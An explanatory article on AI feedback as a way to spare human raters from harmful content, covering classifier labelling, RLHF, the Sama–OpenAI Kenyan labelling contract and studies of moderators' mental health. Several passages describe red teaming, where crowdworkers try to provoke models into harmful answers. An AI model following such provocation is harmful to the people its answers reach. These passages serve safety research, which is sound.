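# Sparing human raters exposure to harmful content as a motive for AI feedback

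## Why AI safety training needed people to read harmful text

AI feedback is the use of a language model, instead of a person, to judge text that a language model has written. Chatbot developers use these judgements to train their models not to give abusive or dangerous answers. This training used to depend on raters, people whom an AI developer pays, usually through an outsourcing firm, to read, compare or label text or images. (Research papers also call them labellers, annotators or crowdworkers.) Raters often have to read, see or write disturbing material, and developers have defended AI feedback partly as a way to reduce this exposure.

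### Why the models needed correcting

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in a vast quantity of writing, most of it copied from the web. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper on the InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out that predicting text is a different aim from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. If the text so far is an insult, the most likely continuation may well be another insult, and a model that writes it has predicted correctly.

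The web contains plenty of such text. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) audited three of the large web collections on which developers train models. They classed 2.1 to 4.1% of the material as toxic, meaning that it promotes harm, for example by romanticising suicide or urging hatred of an ethnic group. These percentages are rough because the sorting was automated, and the labelling prompt missed about a fifth of the toxic pages in a test set of 491 that two human experts had read.

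*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a collection of 100,000 sentence openings from the web, showed that several models could write highly toxic text even when the opening contained no toxic language. Models trained only on Wikipedia did so less, and *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) took this as a sign that the toxicity comes from the training data. Later models still had the problem. Mendu and colleagues collected 10,376 outputs from leading models on a test designed to bring out harmful text, and 26.7% were harmful.

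Dangerous advice also comes from the training that makes a model useful, because a model trained only to help will help with harmful requests too. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that models trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

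Cleaning the web text beforehand solves only part of this problem. A keyword filter that deletes pages about self-harm also deletes suicide-prevention advice, and Mendu and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that overly aggressive filtering can make a model's output more toxic. So developers also correct the model afterwards, which requires showing it which texts are bad. Most people can tell at a glance whether something is a threat or a joke, or a medical explanation or an incitement, but nobody has written a rule that does so reliably. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to have its greatest advantage in such cases, where intuitions are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. Developers therefore had people read and judge thousands of examples, and trained a model to learn the pattern from their verdicts.

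### Four tasks that expose raters

The simplest of these jobs is labelling passages for a content classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples to flag harmful text or images. The rater assigns each passage to a category from a written list. Suppose the passage is a post on a school forum: "Nobody sit with Priya at lunch this week, and pass it on." The rater would mark it as harassment, but not as violence. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the list behind OpenAI's classifier. Its five main categories were sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Some had grades of severity, so a rater had to distinguish a threat of violence from an extremely graphic description of it. The finished classifier can screen both users' messages and the model's answers.

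Harmful text is rare in ordinary use, so developers search for it when choosing what to label, and raters see a much higher concentration of it than ordinary users do. In the traffic that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04% of prompts involved self-harm, so a rater would have to read about 2,500 random prompts to find one. The OpenAI team therefore scored the traffic with an early version of the classifier and gave raters a mixture of random samples, probably harmful ones and borderline ones. This found up to 22 times as many harmful passages as random sampling. When there were still too few real examples, the team had GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, write more, including imaginary forum posts about self-harm, and people labelled those too.

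Raters compare model answers for a different purpose, to change how the model itself writes. This comparison is the human part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In Ouyang and colleagues' version, raters first wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to the same prompt. A separate model, the preference model, learned from these rankings to score new answers. The developers then trained the language model, by trial and error, to write answers that scored highly.

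Ranking K answers produces K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so ranking nine produces 36. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the preference model estimates the probability that a rater prefers A as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the rater is nearly certain to prefer the higher-scoring answer when the gap is large. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. The preference model can then score new answers without anyone reading them.

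Suppose a user asks how to get even with a neighbour whose dog barks all night. One answer is to play loud music at three in the morning, and the other is to write a friendly note and then call the council. A rater who picks the note as the less harmful answer has given a harmlessness label. If the rater were instead asked which answer serves the user better, the choice would be a helpfulness label. Bai and colleagues collected the two kinds separately. The two goals conflict, since a model that refuses every request is harmless but unhelpful, and preference models trained mainly on one kind of label did much worse than chance on the other.

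Much of this comparison work is dull, and raters marked only 6.9% of the prompts in OpenAI's comparison training set as sensitive. But people could be exposed to harmful text before they were hired. Ouyang and colleagues chose their raters partly by showing candidates text that might be toxic, sexual or violent and checking whether they flagged the same passages as the researchers.

Harmlessness comparisons need harmful answers, which polite users seldom draw out. Developers can get them through red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output in order to find and correct the fault. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to get Anthropic's models to say offensive and harmful things. After each message, the worker saw two answers and chose the more harmful one.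 This usually continued for up to four turns, and the worker then rated the success of the attack from 0 to 4. In a mild case, a worker might pose as an employee who wants a colleague blamed for a lost parcel, ask for a convincing story, and choose the answer that provides one over the answer that hesitates. The choices trained a preference model for harmlessness, which could then steer other models away from the answers that workers had chosen as more harmful.

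Unlike raters doing the other tasks, red teamers write harmful text as well as reading it. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) describe red teamers who take on the persona of a harasser or a trafficker and may first have to research how such people behave. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) call this interactional labour, as distinct from the mainly observational work of reviewing what others have posted. A few people can also end up doing most of the work. In Anthropic's project, about 50 people produced roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks.

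After a model is trained, raters read its output again to measure how often it is still harmful and to compare it with other models. They record whether each answer contains violent content, denigrates a protected group or gives harmful advice. For one test, Ouyang and colleagues had raters score continuations of 1,729 openings from *RealToxicityPrompts* on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 2 (unambiguously toxic). Given "My brother-in-law is such a", a model might add "lazy lump that even the dog avoids him", and a rater might give it a 1. The researchers tested three models, each with and without an instruction to be respectful, which produced about 10,000 continuations. They had deliberately included many highly toxic openings.

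People often disagree about such grades. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers read each of 1,000 red-teaming conversations that other people had written and judge how successful the attack was. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. Low agreement is a reason to have several people grade the same text, which exposes more people to harmful content.

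AI feedback replaces the human rater with a model. In the simplest case, the developer gives a model a user's request, two candidate answers and a written instruction, and asks which answer is better. The developer then trains a preference model on these choices, just as with human raters' choices. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) called this approach reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. A model can also label passages, attack another model or grade its answers, so in principle AI feedback can be used for all four tasks.

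### A workforce inherited from social media

AI developers could draw on a labour market that social media companies had already built for content moderation, the work of reviewing what users post and removing what breaks the rules. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) traces this work back to unpaid volunteers who enforced the norms of early online communities. As platforms grew, they first used their own staff, whose early guidance was little more than to take down a post if it made them feel bad. Later they hired large numbers of contract workers. Gillespie and colleagues note that the categories of content moderators review closely match those in AI safety work, from graphic violence and hate speech to self-harm and child abuse.

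Moderation was already a form of labelling because, as Williams, Miceli and Gebru point out in *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence*, companies use moderators' decisions to train automatic filters. The same people often do both jobs. In a 2023 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 24 of 67 workers did moderation as well as data labelling. The researchers recruited participants through contacts and referrals, so the share may differ across the industry as a whole.

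The other origin is crowdwork, in which a website splits a large job into tiny paid tasks. Amazon's Mechanical Turk made it popular, and Williams and colleagues describe how researchers used it to label ImageNet, the 2009 image collection that helped start the current wave of AI. By 2019 OpenAI was buying comparisons of model answers from a labelling company, Scale AI. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how OpenAI's software sent a prompt and four candidate answers and received a number from 0 to 3, which left very little connection between the developer and the person doing the reading.

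In other arrangements, raters have closer contact with the developer. The roughly 40 raters for InstructGPT came through Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork, and could ask OpenAI's researchers questions in a shared chat room. The most distant arrangement uses an outsourcing firm with its own offices and staff. Hellerstein's *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (2023) describes Sama, a San Francisco company with a large site in Nairobi, as the middleman that supplied most of Facebook's moderation for Africa. Billy Perrigo, who reported on Sama for TIME, recalled in CJR's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* (2023) that the company also labelled passages for OpenAI. Some arrangements involve more than one intermediary. Meta, which owns Facebook, hired the Canadian firm Telus International, which operated in Barcelona through a local company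 that employed the moderators.

### Who answers for a rater's health

Modern workplace safety rests on the principle that employers must identify hazards and protect staff from them. Pendse and colleagues want to apply this principle to red teaming, but they note that many moderators and red teamers are not formal employees of the companies they serve and may lack benefits that cover mental healthcare. The principle also assumes that one employer controls the working conditions, while outsourcing splits that control. The client decides what kind of material workers read and what the labels should be, while the outsourcing firm signs the employment contract and runs the office. A freelancer on a crowdwork site may have no employer at all.

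Non-disclosure agreements have kept workers from speaking about their conditions. Gillespie and colleagues add that monitoring red teamers' wellbeing increases a company's legal risk if the findings are bad, which gives the company a reason not to monitor it. A developer can still choose to look after people it does not employ. Ganguli and colleagues warned their crowdworkers about the content, let reviewers preview a harmful conversation and skip it, and surveyed how they felt. These protections were voluntary, so crowdworkers on another project would get only what its organisers were willing to provide.

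Courts are now hearing disputes over the division of responsibility, mostly in cases about moderators. The Straits Times reports in *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) that Telus laid off 2,062 workers in Spain in 2025, citing the end of its contract with Meta, and that a union has sued both companies. The case concerns dismissals, but it shows how people can lose their jobs because of a client's decision when another company employs them.

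In Kenya, the dispute is about moderators' health. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni) reports on a suit in which one worker accuses both Meta and Sama's Kenyan company of abuse and intimidation. According to *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026), the legal fight there tests whether Meta can avoid responsibility for the welfare of moderators it never formally employed. The question has become more pressing since Sama began to liquidate, and in November 2026 the firm was reported to be selling its assets (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). If the courts hold that only the direct employer is responsible, injured workers may be left with a claim against a company that no longer exists.

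## The Kenyan labelling contract behind ChatGPT's content filter

The best-known case of raters reading harmful text for a chatbot is a small job that Sama did for OpenAI between November 2021 and March 2022. Billy Perrigo reported it in TIME on 18 January 2023, under the headline *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour to Make ChatGPT Less Toxic*. He had read hundreds of pages of the two companies' internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four Sama employees who had worked on the project and who spoke anonymously because they feared for their livelihoods. The contract terms and payments are documented, but the description of daily work relies mostly on those employees' memories, and Sama disputes some of it.

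### What OpenAI bought

OpenAI wanted a content classifier because GPT-3 was prone to producing violent, sexist and racist text. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that Sama's workers in Kenya had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which OpenAI later built into ChatGPT. Their labels also helped the company remove toxic text from its training data.

TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT*, based on interviews with two of the workers, presents the job as part of RLHF. But these workers sorted passages into categories, and neither they nor TIME mentions comparing chatbot answers. AI feedback could therefore have spared them this work only if the model could label the passages itself, rather than just pick the better of two answers.

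OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total, for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Sama split around three dozen workers into three teams, one for each subject. From November, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, each about 100 to well over 1,000 words long. Some described child sexual abuse, bestiality, murder, suicide, torture or incest in graphic detail. Richard Mathenge, who led one of the teams, told TheWrap that the labels for explicit text included child sexual abuse material, erotic sexual content, illegal content and non-sexual content.

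Choosing between such labels could require close reading, because the later part of a text could cast doubt on the label its opening suggested. In early March 2022, one worker was labelling an explicit story that began by depicting a rape but later became ambiguous about consent. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence, and the document that TIME saw contains no reply.

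All four employees Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading about a man sexually abusing an animal in front of a child. Perrigo later told CJR that he was used to interviewing Facebook moderators, who watch videos, and did not at first understand how text could traumatise anyone. One of his sources told him that the content "seeps into your brain" after weeks and months of reading.

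### Pay, pace and support

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, six to nine times what the workers took home. Most workers were agents, the most junior grade. An agent earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings (about $170) a month, plus a bonus of around $70 because the material was explicit. Sama also paid commission for accuracy and speed. After tax, agents took home at least $1.32 an hour, or up to $1.44 if they beat every target, while the quality analysts who checked their labels could earn up to $2. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi at the time was $1.52 an hour.

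Sama replied that the $12.50 also had to cover infrastructure, benefits, and the salaries of quality analysts and team leaders. So the difference was not all profit, though Sama did not say how much of it was. The workers, Sama and OpenAI also gave TIME different accounts of the working conditions:

| | Workers | Sama | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 | Set no productivity targets |
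| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 | Paid Sama $12.50 and left wages to Sama |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers had the option of group sessions only | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time | Had understood that Sama offered one-to-one counselling |

The disagreement over pace matters most because the quota determined how much harmful text each worker read. A worker had nearly eight minutes per passage at 70 passages a shift, but just over two minutes at 250. Two minutes is too short for most people to read 1,000 words, let alone judge them. Workers could have kept up the faster pace only if most passages were short or they did not read every one to the end.

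Wangari (2024), in *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions*, quotes Mathenge as recalling an even higher target for his team, 250 to 350 pages a day. He was speaking two years after the project ended, and he may have meant a different team or month from the employees who spoke to Perrigo. TIME attributes its figure to three employees and not to a document, so the quota remains uncertain by a factor of at least two.

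The accounts of counselling are easier to reconcile, because Sama described what workers were entitled to, while the workers described what they received. The workers agreed they had a right to see "wellness" counsellors, but said pressure to be productive made sessions rare. The accounts do conflict over one-to-one sessions, which Sama said everyone was entitled to but one employee said managers had repeatedly refused. Mathenge told TheWrap that a counsellor did come, but asked basic questions, such as people's names, and did not seem qualified.

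OpenAI said it had believed conditions were much better. It had understood that workers could opt out of any task without penalty, that their exposure to explicit content would be limited, and that only people with specific training would handle sensitive material. Neither article gives the limit, but any meaningful one is hard to reconcile with the routine Mathenge described of nine hours a day, five days a week. OpenAI told TheWrap that it had hired Sama partly because of the firm's commitment to good practices, and that it had since asked Sama for more information about conditions. In these statements, OpenAI did not describe any checks it had made during the work.

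### The image pilot

In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot project for OpenAI that involved collecting sexual and violent images. The project appears unrelated to ChatGPT. OpenAI, which also makes image generators, did not tell TIME what the images were for, but said that labelling harmful images was a necessary step in making its tools safer.

Sama delivered a sample of 1,400 images, for which OpenAI paid $787.50, or about 56 cents each. In a billing document, the images were categorized by OpenAI's internal codes. Some were labelled C4, for child sexual abuse. Others were labelled C3, which included bestiality, rape and sexual slavery, or V3, for graphic images of death, violence or serious injury. Some of the material was illegal under American law.

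According to Sama, the pilot agreement did not mention illegal content, and OpenAI sent "additional instructions" covering some illegal categories only after work had started. Sama said its East African staff raised the alarm immediately and the company then stopped the pilot. It also dismissed people who had not properly vetted the request.

OpenAI called the episode a miscommunication. It said it had never wanted C4 images, because its filters did not need them and its employees were instructed to avoid them. The company had first confirmed receiving 1,400 images that included C4 material. It later said it had not opened the images in question and so could not confirm that any were C4. Both statements can be true if the first only repeated the categories on the paperwork. Whether OpenAI asked for the illegal images, even by mistake, depends on the wording of the additional instructions,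 which TIME does not quote.

### Why Sama withdrew

Within weeks Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months before the contracts were due to end. Sama said it ended the pilot and gave notice on everything else because of the request for illegal images. In late February, its human resources staff told the text labellers that the company did not want to expose its employees to such material again.

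Four employees said their managors also attributed the decision to *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop*, TIME's investigation of Sama's moderation work for Facebook, published on 14 February. Internal messages show that Sama's executives were struggling with the publicity. A Lufthansa subsidiary wanted its name off Sama's website and later stopped doing business with the firm. On 17 February, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, told senior colleagues, "We are going to be winding down the OpenAI work."

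The image pilot and the Facebook story fell in the same month, so both may have contributed to Sama's decision to leave OpenAI. Sama had reason to leave OpenAI in particular because of the illegal images, and to act quickly because of the press coverage. Its workers had been reading the text since November, so concern about the text alone does not explain the timing. Sama also kept other disturbing work in 2022, under a $3.9 million contract with Facebook worth nearly twenty times as much as the OpenAI contracts. Moderators on that contract watched executions, rape and child abuse. Sama did not announce until January 2023 that it would not renew the contract, a decision that eliminated about 200 jobs in Nairobi.

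The workers objected to the cancellation. "We replied that for us, it was a way to provide for our families," one of the text labellers told TIME. Sama moved most of the three dozen to other projects, and the rest lost their jobs. The new projects paid less and did not carry the $70 bonus, which had made up 29% of an agent's monthly pay before commission. Even those who stayed therefore lost substantial income when they no longer had to read the material. Sama delivered its last labels in March. Because the contracts ended early, OpenAI did not pay the full $200,000, and it put their value at about $150,000.

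In his interview with CJR, Perrigo brought up OpenAI's claim, made in a paper, that its newer model GPT-4 could moderate content about as well as people. If that was true, he said, it would be good news in one sense, because moderation would no longer need large numbers of workers. But he added that the people who had been doing the work would lose their jobs and gain nothing.

Their objection is weak evidence that the work did them no harm. Mathenge took his job during the pandemic, when Kenya's economy was struggling, and told TheWrap that finding work in a developing country was "a blessing in itself". People with few other ways to earn a living may defend a job that is making them ill. The objection does show that taking the material away without replacing the income created a new problem for Sama's staff, even though it solved one for the company.

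### Complaints about the material and complaints about the job

Several workers have since described their experience under their own names. Mophat Okinyi, a quality analyst on Mathenge's team, told TheWrap that repeated exposure to explicit text had led to insomnia, anxiety, depression and panic attacks, and that his wife had noticed the change in him and left. Kings Korodi told Wangari that he began to dream about what he read, and bought whatever antidepressants he could afford. Mathenge said that seeing children running around at home brought back passages about abuse. These are the workers' own accounts, not clinical findings, but all three men attribute their distress to the text they read.

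The workers also complained about how Sama ran the job, including the low pay, the daily quota, the poor counselling and contracts that did not explain what the work would involve. A model that labelled the passages would have removed the cause of Okinyi's and Korodi's symptoms, but it would not have improved pay or conditions for anyone still employed to do other labelling. Sama could have improved the job without automation by raising wages and telling applicants what they would be reading.

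Pace and support belong partly to both groups. A worker who reads 250 passages a day reads more than three times as much harmful content as one who reads 70, and a worker who can refuse a passage may avoid the worst of it. If Sama had provided the opt-outs and limits that OpenAI said it expected, the raters would have read less of it even with people doing all the labelling.

Mathenge mostly demands better working conditions. In *Data Workers Organizing* (2024), a documentary about the founding of the African Content Moderators Union, he asks for living wages, open recruitment, training and a role for unions. He and Okinyi are also proud of their work. Okinyi told TheWrap that he was glad to see ChatGPT become famous, although "making it safe destroyed my family".

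Later coverage is sometimes unclear about which client a worker was labelling for. Business Today's *Kenyan OpenAI Workers Fight for Safer Workplaces, Higher Pay* presents interviews from the American television programme 60 Minutes as accounts of work for OpenAI. Fasica, one of the people quoted, remembers seeing dismembered bodies and the victims of drone attacks, which does not fit a contract for labelling text. The report by CBS News, which makes the programme, refers to projects for both Meta and OpenAI. Since this coverage does not establish who worked on which project, it is safer not to count the interviews as evidence about the OpenAI contracts.

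### The petition and what came of it

In July 2023 four former workers, Mathenge, Okinyi, Alex Mwaura Kairu and Bill Kelvin Mulinya, petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate OpenAI and Sama. According to *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation* (Musau, 2023), they said that their temporary contracts had not properly described the work, that they had developed post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and other illnesses, and that Sama had sent them home while they were ill. Nairobi News' *ChatGPT trainers want Parliament to probe exposure to harmful content* adds that they had not received all the money they were owed.

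The petitioners said they had received no psychosocial support during the contract, but the employees who spoke to TIME said that sessions were rare, and Mathenge himself told TheWrap about a counsellor who came. There is therefore better evidence that support was poor than that there was none.

The petitioners asked parliament to investigate Sama and the other firms that do moderation and AI work for foreign technology companies, and to examine whether the labour ministry had protected workers. They proposed revoking the licences of firms that contributed to exploitation, passing a law on the outsourcing of harmful technology work, and giving outsourced staff better protection under the Employment Act. Another proposed amendment would have made exposure to harmful content an occupational hazard under Kenya's health and safety law.

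In ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition*, OpenAI acknowledged that this was "challenging work", called the workers' efforts immensely valuable and said that people should do such work "humanely and willingly". It said it had therefore written its own ethical and wellness standards for annotators. It did not respond to the specific claims about illness and missing support, or suggest that a model might take over the labelling. It described human annotation as one of its many ways of collecting feedback.

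Three years later there was no sign that parliament had acted on the petition. The *Petitions Tracker 2026* of Kenya's National Assembly lists 118 petitions from November 2022 onwards, with their status on 20 August 2026, and none concerns Sama, OpenAI or content moderators. It does include a request to ban TikTok, which the Speaker presented in August 2023, a month after the workers filed their petition. A committee reported on it in 2024 and the Assembly adopted the report in February 2026. Gaps in the 2023 numbering suggest that some petitions never reached the floor. The workers' petition may have been one of them, but the tracker doesn't include an explanation for the gaps.

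Musa Nyandusi, the labour ministry's secretary for occupational safety and health, came closer to accepting the workers' argument. He told Wangari in 2024 that employers must provide a safe workplace and that the government had recognised loopholes in its safety policy.

The courts have dealt mainly with moderation for Meta. TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* reports that a September 2024 ruling, in a dispute begun by former Sama employees, allowed workers to sue outsourcing firms in Kenya. A bill to regulate the outsourcing industry followed, and many technology workers saw it as protecting the foreign clients. Thirty-five of them went to court to stop it. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, they pointed out that Kenya's president had promised in December 2024 to change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits. Radio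 Generation's *Senate resists court challenge to tech firms’ immunity law* reports that the Senate called the case premature because the courts could still review the law after it passed.

Sama's business in Kenya has shrunk. In April, Nzomo (2026) reported in *BPO giant Samasource to cut over 1,000 jobs after Meta ends contract* that the firm would lay off 1,108 people there.

None of these proceedings has tested the disputed facts of the OpenAI contracts. When the four workers filed their petition, Nairobi News noted that they had not yet sued either company. Fairwork (2025), a project that rates working conditions against minimum standards, has assessed Sama at the company's invitation, but its latest assessment came more than two years after Sama left content moderation. By then it was too late to observe how many passages a rater had to read in a shift or whether anyone could refuse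 one.

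## How labelling harmful content affects the people who do it

The Nairobi labellers blamed their insomnia and panic attacks on the text they had read. These few accounts cannot show how common such symptoms are or whether the reading caused them. Hardly anyone has studied raters directly, so most of the evidence concerns content moderators. Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators*, reviewed what was known about the job's psychological effects and how to test remedies. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) still found only a few studies, with little agreement on what to measure. Even fewer studies follow moderators over time, so *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) uses research on emergency dispatchers, journalists and social workers.

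### Surveys and interviews of moderators

Three recent studies are the most informative. Spence and DeMarco (*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, 2025) surveyed staff at a company that moderates content for the entertainment industry. Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (*Beyond Content Exposure*, 2026) surveyed people in Africa who had mostly moderated for TikTok or Meta, and interviewed 15 of them. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (*I've Seen Enough*, 2025) surveyed moderators in several countries, then ran a smaller study near Seattle with clinical interviews and a comparison group. They looked for depression and for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which memories of a terrible event keep returning and the person avoids reminders of it.

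| Study | Moderators | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spence and DeMarco | 160 at one company, mostly in Asia | None | Average distress score 10.7; a third had symptoms associated with clinical depression |
| Abdelkadir and colleagues | 134 in Africa, current and former | Spence and DeMarco's sample | Average distress score 21.9; 35% severely distressed |
| Gauthier and colleagues, international | 166, recruited through contractors | None | By questionnaire, 25.9% had probable PTSD and 48.5% probable depression |
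| Gauthier and colleagues, United States | 19 | 26 data labellers and technical support staff | PTSD by questionnaire: 26% against 15%; by interview: one person against none |

The distress scores come from the CORE-10, ten questions about the past week, each scored from 0 to 4. A total of 10 or less is in the non-clinical range, and 25 or more means severe distress. The average moderator at Spence and DeMarco's company scored just above the non-clinical range, while the African average was twice as high.

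Some of that difference may come from who answered. About 80% of the company's moderators took part, so the respondents were not only the unhappy ones, but they were all still in the job. Abdelkadir and colleagues found that former TikTok moderators averaged 21.1, against 17.2 for current ones, so a staff survey may miss the people worst affected. Their own survey may have the opposite bias, because they recruited through moderators' online groups, where people with symptoms or grievances may have been keener to reply. Spence and DeMarco had the same worry about an earlier anonymous survey, in which 34.6% of respondents were moderately to severely distressed, compared with 24.4% at the company.

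Questionnaires can also overstate how many people are ill. When Gauthier and colleagues had trained interviewers assess their 19 American moderators, the number with PTSD fell from five to one. The 25.9% in the international sample might also fall if those people were interviewed. The paper also gives a figure of 47.8%, which covers only the 90 people who reported a trauma serious enough to count towards a diagnosis.

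The interviews did find more depression among the moderators. Three of them had a current mood disorder, and none of the comparison group did. These numbers are very small, and if three cases were spread at random among the 45 participants, all three would be moderators about 7% of the time. Moderators were also about twice as likely to have had major depression in the past (58% against 27%), but some of those episodes may have happened before they took the job.

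The paper also reports a large gap in the severity of PTSD symptoms, but much of it results from how symptoms were rated. Interviewers rated them only in people with a qualifying trauma, a group that included all 19 moderators but only one person from the comparison group. No one assessed the participants before they started work, so the study cannot rule out that people already at risk of depression were more likely to become moderators.

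### The diagnoses in the Kenyan lawsuit

The highest rates of illness come from the lawsuit against Meta and Sama in Nairobi. In December 2024 the moderators' lawyers filed medical reports by Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital. *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) reports that Kanyanya diagnosed more than 140 people with PTSD and other conditions. According to *Ex-Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Meta Over PTSD from Graphic Content*, 81% had severe PTSD symptoms.

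Unlike the surveys, these reports are based on a psychiatrist's examinations, so they are good evidence that many former moderators were seriously ill. They also suggest that the illness lasts. In an affidavit quoted in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, Kanyanya said that many were still in a precarious state about a year after they stopped moderating.

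But the reports cannot show how often moderation makes people ill, because they cover only people who sued. Of the 185 moderators in the case, Kanyanya examined about 140, nearly all of whom seem to have received a diagnosis. Almost everyone in the group may have been ill, or the people with symptoms may have been the ones who came forward. Litigants also have a financial reason to emphasise their symptoms. The migrant moderators want 140 million Kenyan shillings each, according to The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*. They had also moved to another country and lost their jobs there, and a diagnosis made afterwards cannot separate the effects of those events from the effects of the videos.

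Healthy moderators also had reasons to join the case. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta*, the moderators also complained that Sama had dismissed them without a redundancy notice and that Meta had told its next contractor not to hire them. But Sama cut only about 200 jobs when it stopped doing moderation, so if most of the litigants came from that group, the people with diagnoses made up a large part of the workforce.

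Outside Kenya, there has been some official acceptance that the work can cause illness. Spence and DeMarco cite a Spanish court's ruling that a moderator's work caused their mental illness. Companies have also paid tens of millions of dollars in settlements to moderators with PTSD, although a company may settle simply to end a case. Ngugi reports that in Kenya, a human rights organisation called The Oversight Lab was still calling for compensation in November 2026.

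### What DeepMind's raters reported

The AI company DeepMind surveyed its raters while training a chatbot called Sparrow. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes two tasks that could involve harmful language. In one, a form of red teaming, raters received a rule, such as a ban on threats, and tried to make Sparrow break it. In the other, they read a finished conversation and judged whether Sparrow had broken a rule. The raters were British residents with university degrees, and DeepMind's policy was to pay them at least a living wage.

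After each task, raters reported in the survey how much the language had harmed their emotional or psychological wellbeing, compared with similar tasks without harmful language. They could answer "much more", "somewhat more", "about the same" or "less", or say they had not seen any harmful language.

DeepMind first ran two pilots of the red-teaming task, with 20 and 100 raters. When asked about the effect of harmful language, seven people chose "less" and seven chose "about the same". The other 106 did not think they had seen anything harmful. DeepMind went ahead on this basis, although only 14 of the raters could report on that effect.

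In the full red-teaming study, respondents reported in 12 of 533 completed surveys (2.3%) that the task affected them worse than similar tasks. In the reading task, 13 of 209 raters (6.2%) reported the same. These rates are low, but Glaese and colleagues do not report how many people thought they had seen harmful language. If the share was the same as in the pilots, only about 62 of the 533 surveys came from such people, and 12 is nearly a fifth of 62.

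Much of the material was also mild. DeepMind's harm rules included a ban on pretending to have a body, so a rater could complete a "harm" task by trying to get Sparrow to say that its legs hurt. Another rater pestered it to agree that women cannot park cars. But among 566 conversations in which raters tried to draw out harm of any kind, the researchers also found five with advice on killing or poisoning people and three with advice on suicide. Even so, this exposure was far less severe than reading text about child abuse for nine hours a day, and a survey taken straight after one task cannot detect an effect that builds up over months.

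Other raters have reported much more distress. In a 2021 study of toxic language that Glaese and colleagues cite, Welbl and colleagues found that 62.3% of their raters felt worse effects from labelling toxicity than from labelling other text. Glaese and colleagues found the difference surprising. They suggested that mixing harmful and harmless rules and letting people skip tasks may have helped their own raters, but they did not test this.

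### Text, writing and dose

Moderators often review images and video, while chatbot raters mostly read text, and none of these studies compared the two. Gauthier and colleagues surveyed moderators who could be reviewing text, photos, audio or video, and the results are not broken down by type. In the international sample, people who habitually think in mental pictures had more severe PTSD symptoms. This suggests how a written description could do lasting harm, since someone reading about an assault has to picture it. The American sample did not show a clear link, but it was small.

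For red teamers, writing harmful text may add guilt to the distress of reading it. One DeepMind red teamer told the researchers, "I do feel bad for some of the negative things I said", and added that they did not believe those things. DeepMind then changed its instructions to make clear that it did not take the conversations as a sign of red teamers' real views.

In the Sparrow results, 6.2% of readers reported a worse effect, and red teamers reported one in 2.3% of their surveys. These figures don't establish that reading is worse than writing, because the first counts people and the second counts surveys, and the same person could have filled in several. The red teamers also steered their own conversations, while the readers did not know what was coming.

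There is more evidence about frequency of exposure, and it mostly suggests that more frequent exposure is worse. At Spence and DeMarco's company, moderators who saw distressing material every day scored about 4.5 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Those who saw it less than monthly did only slightly better than the weekly and monthly group. In the African survey, each step up a seven-step frequency scale, from rare exposure to several times a day, was associated with 0.9 more points.

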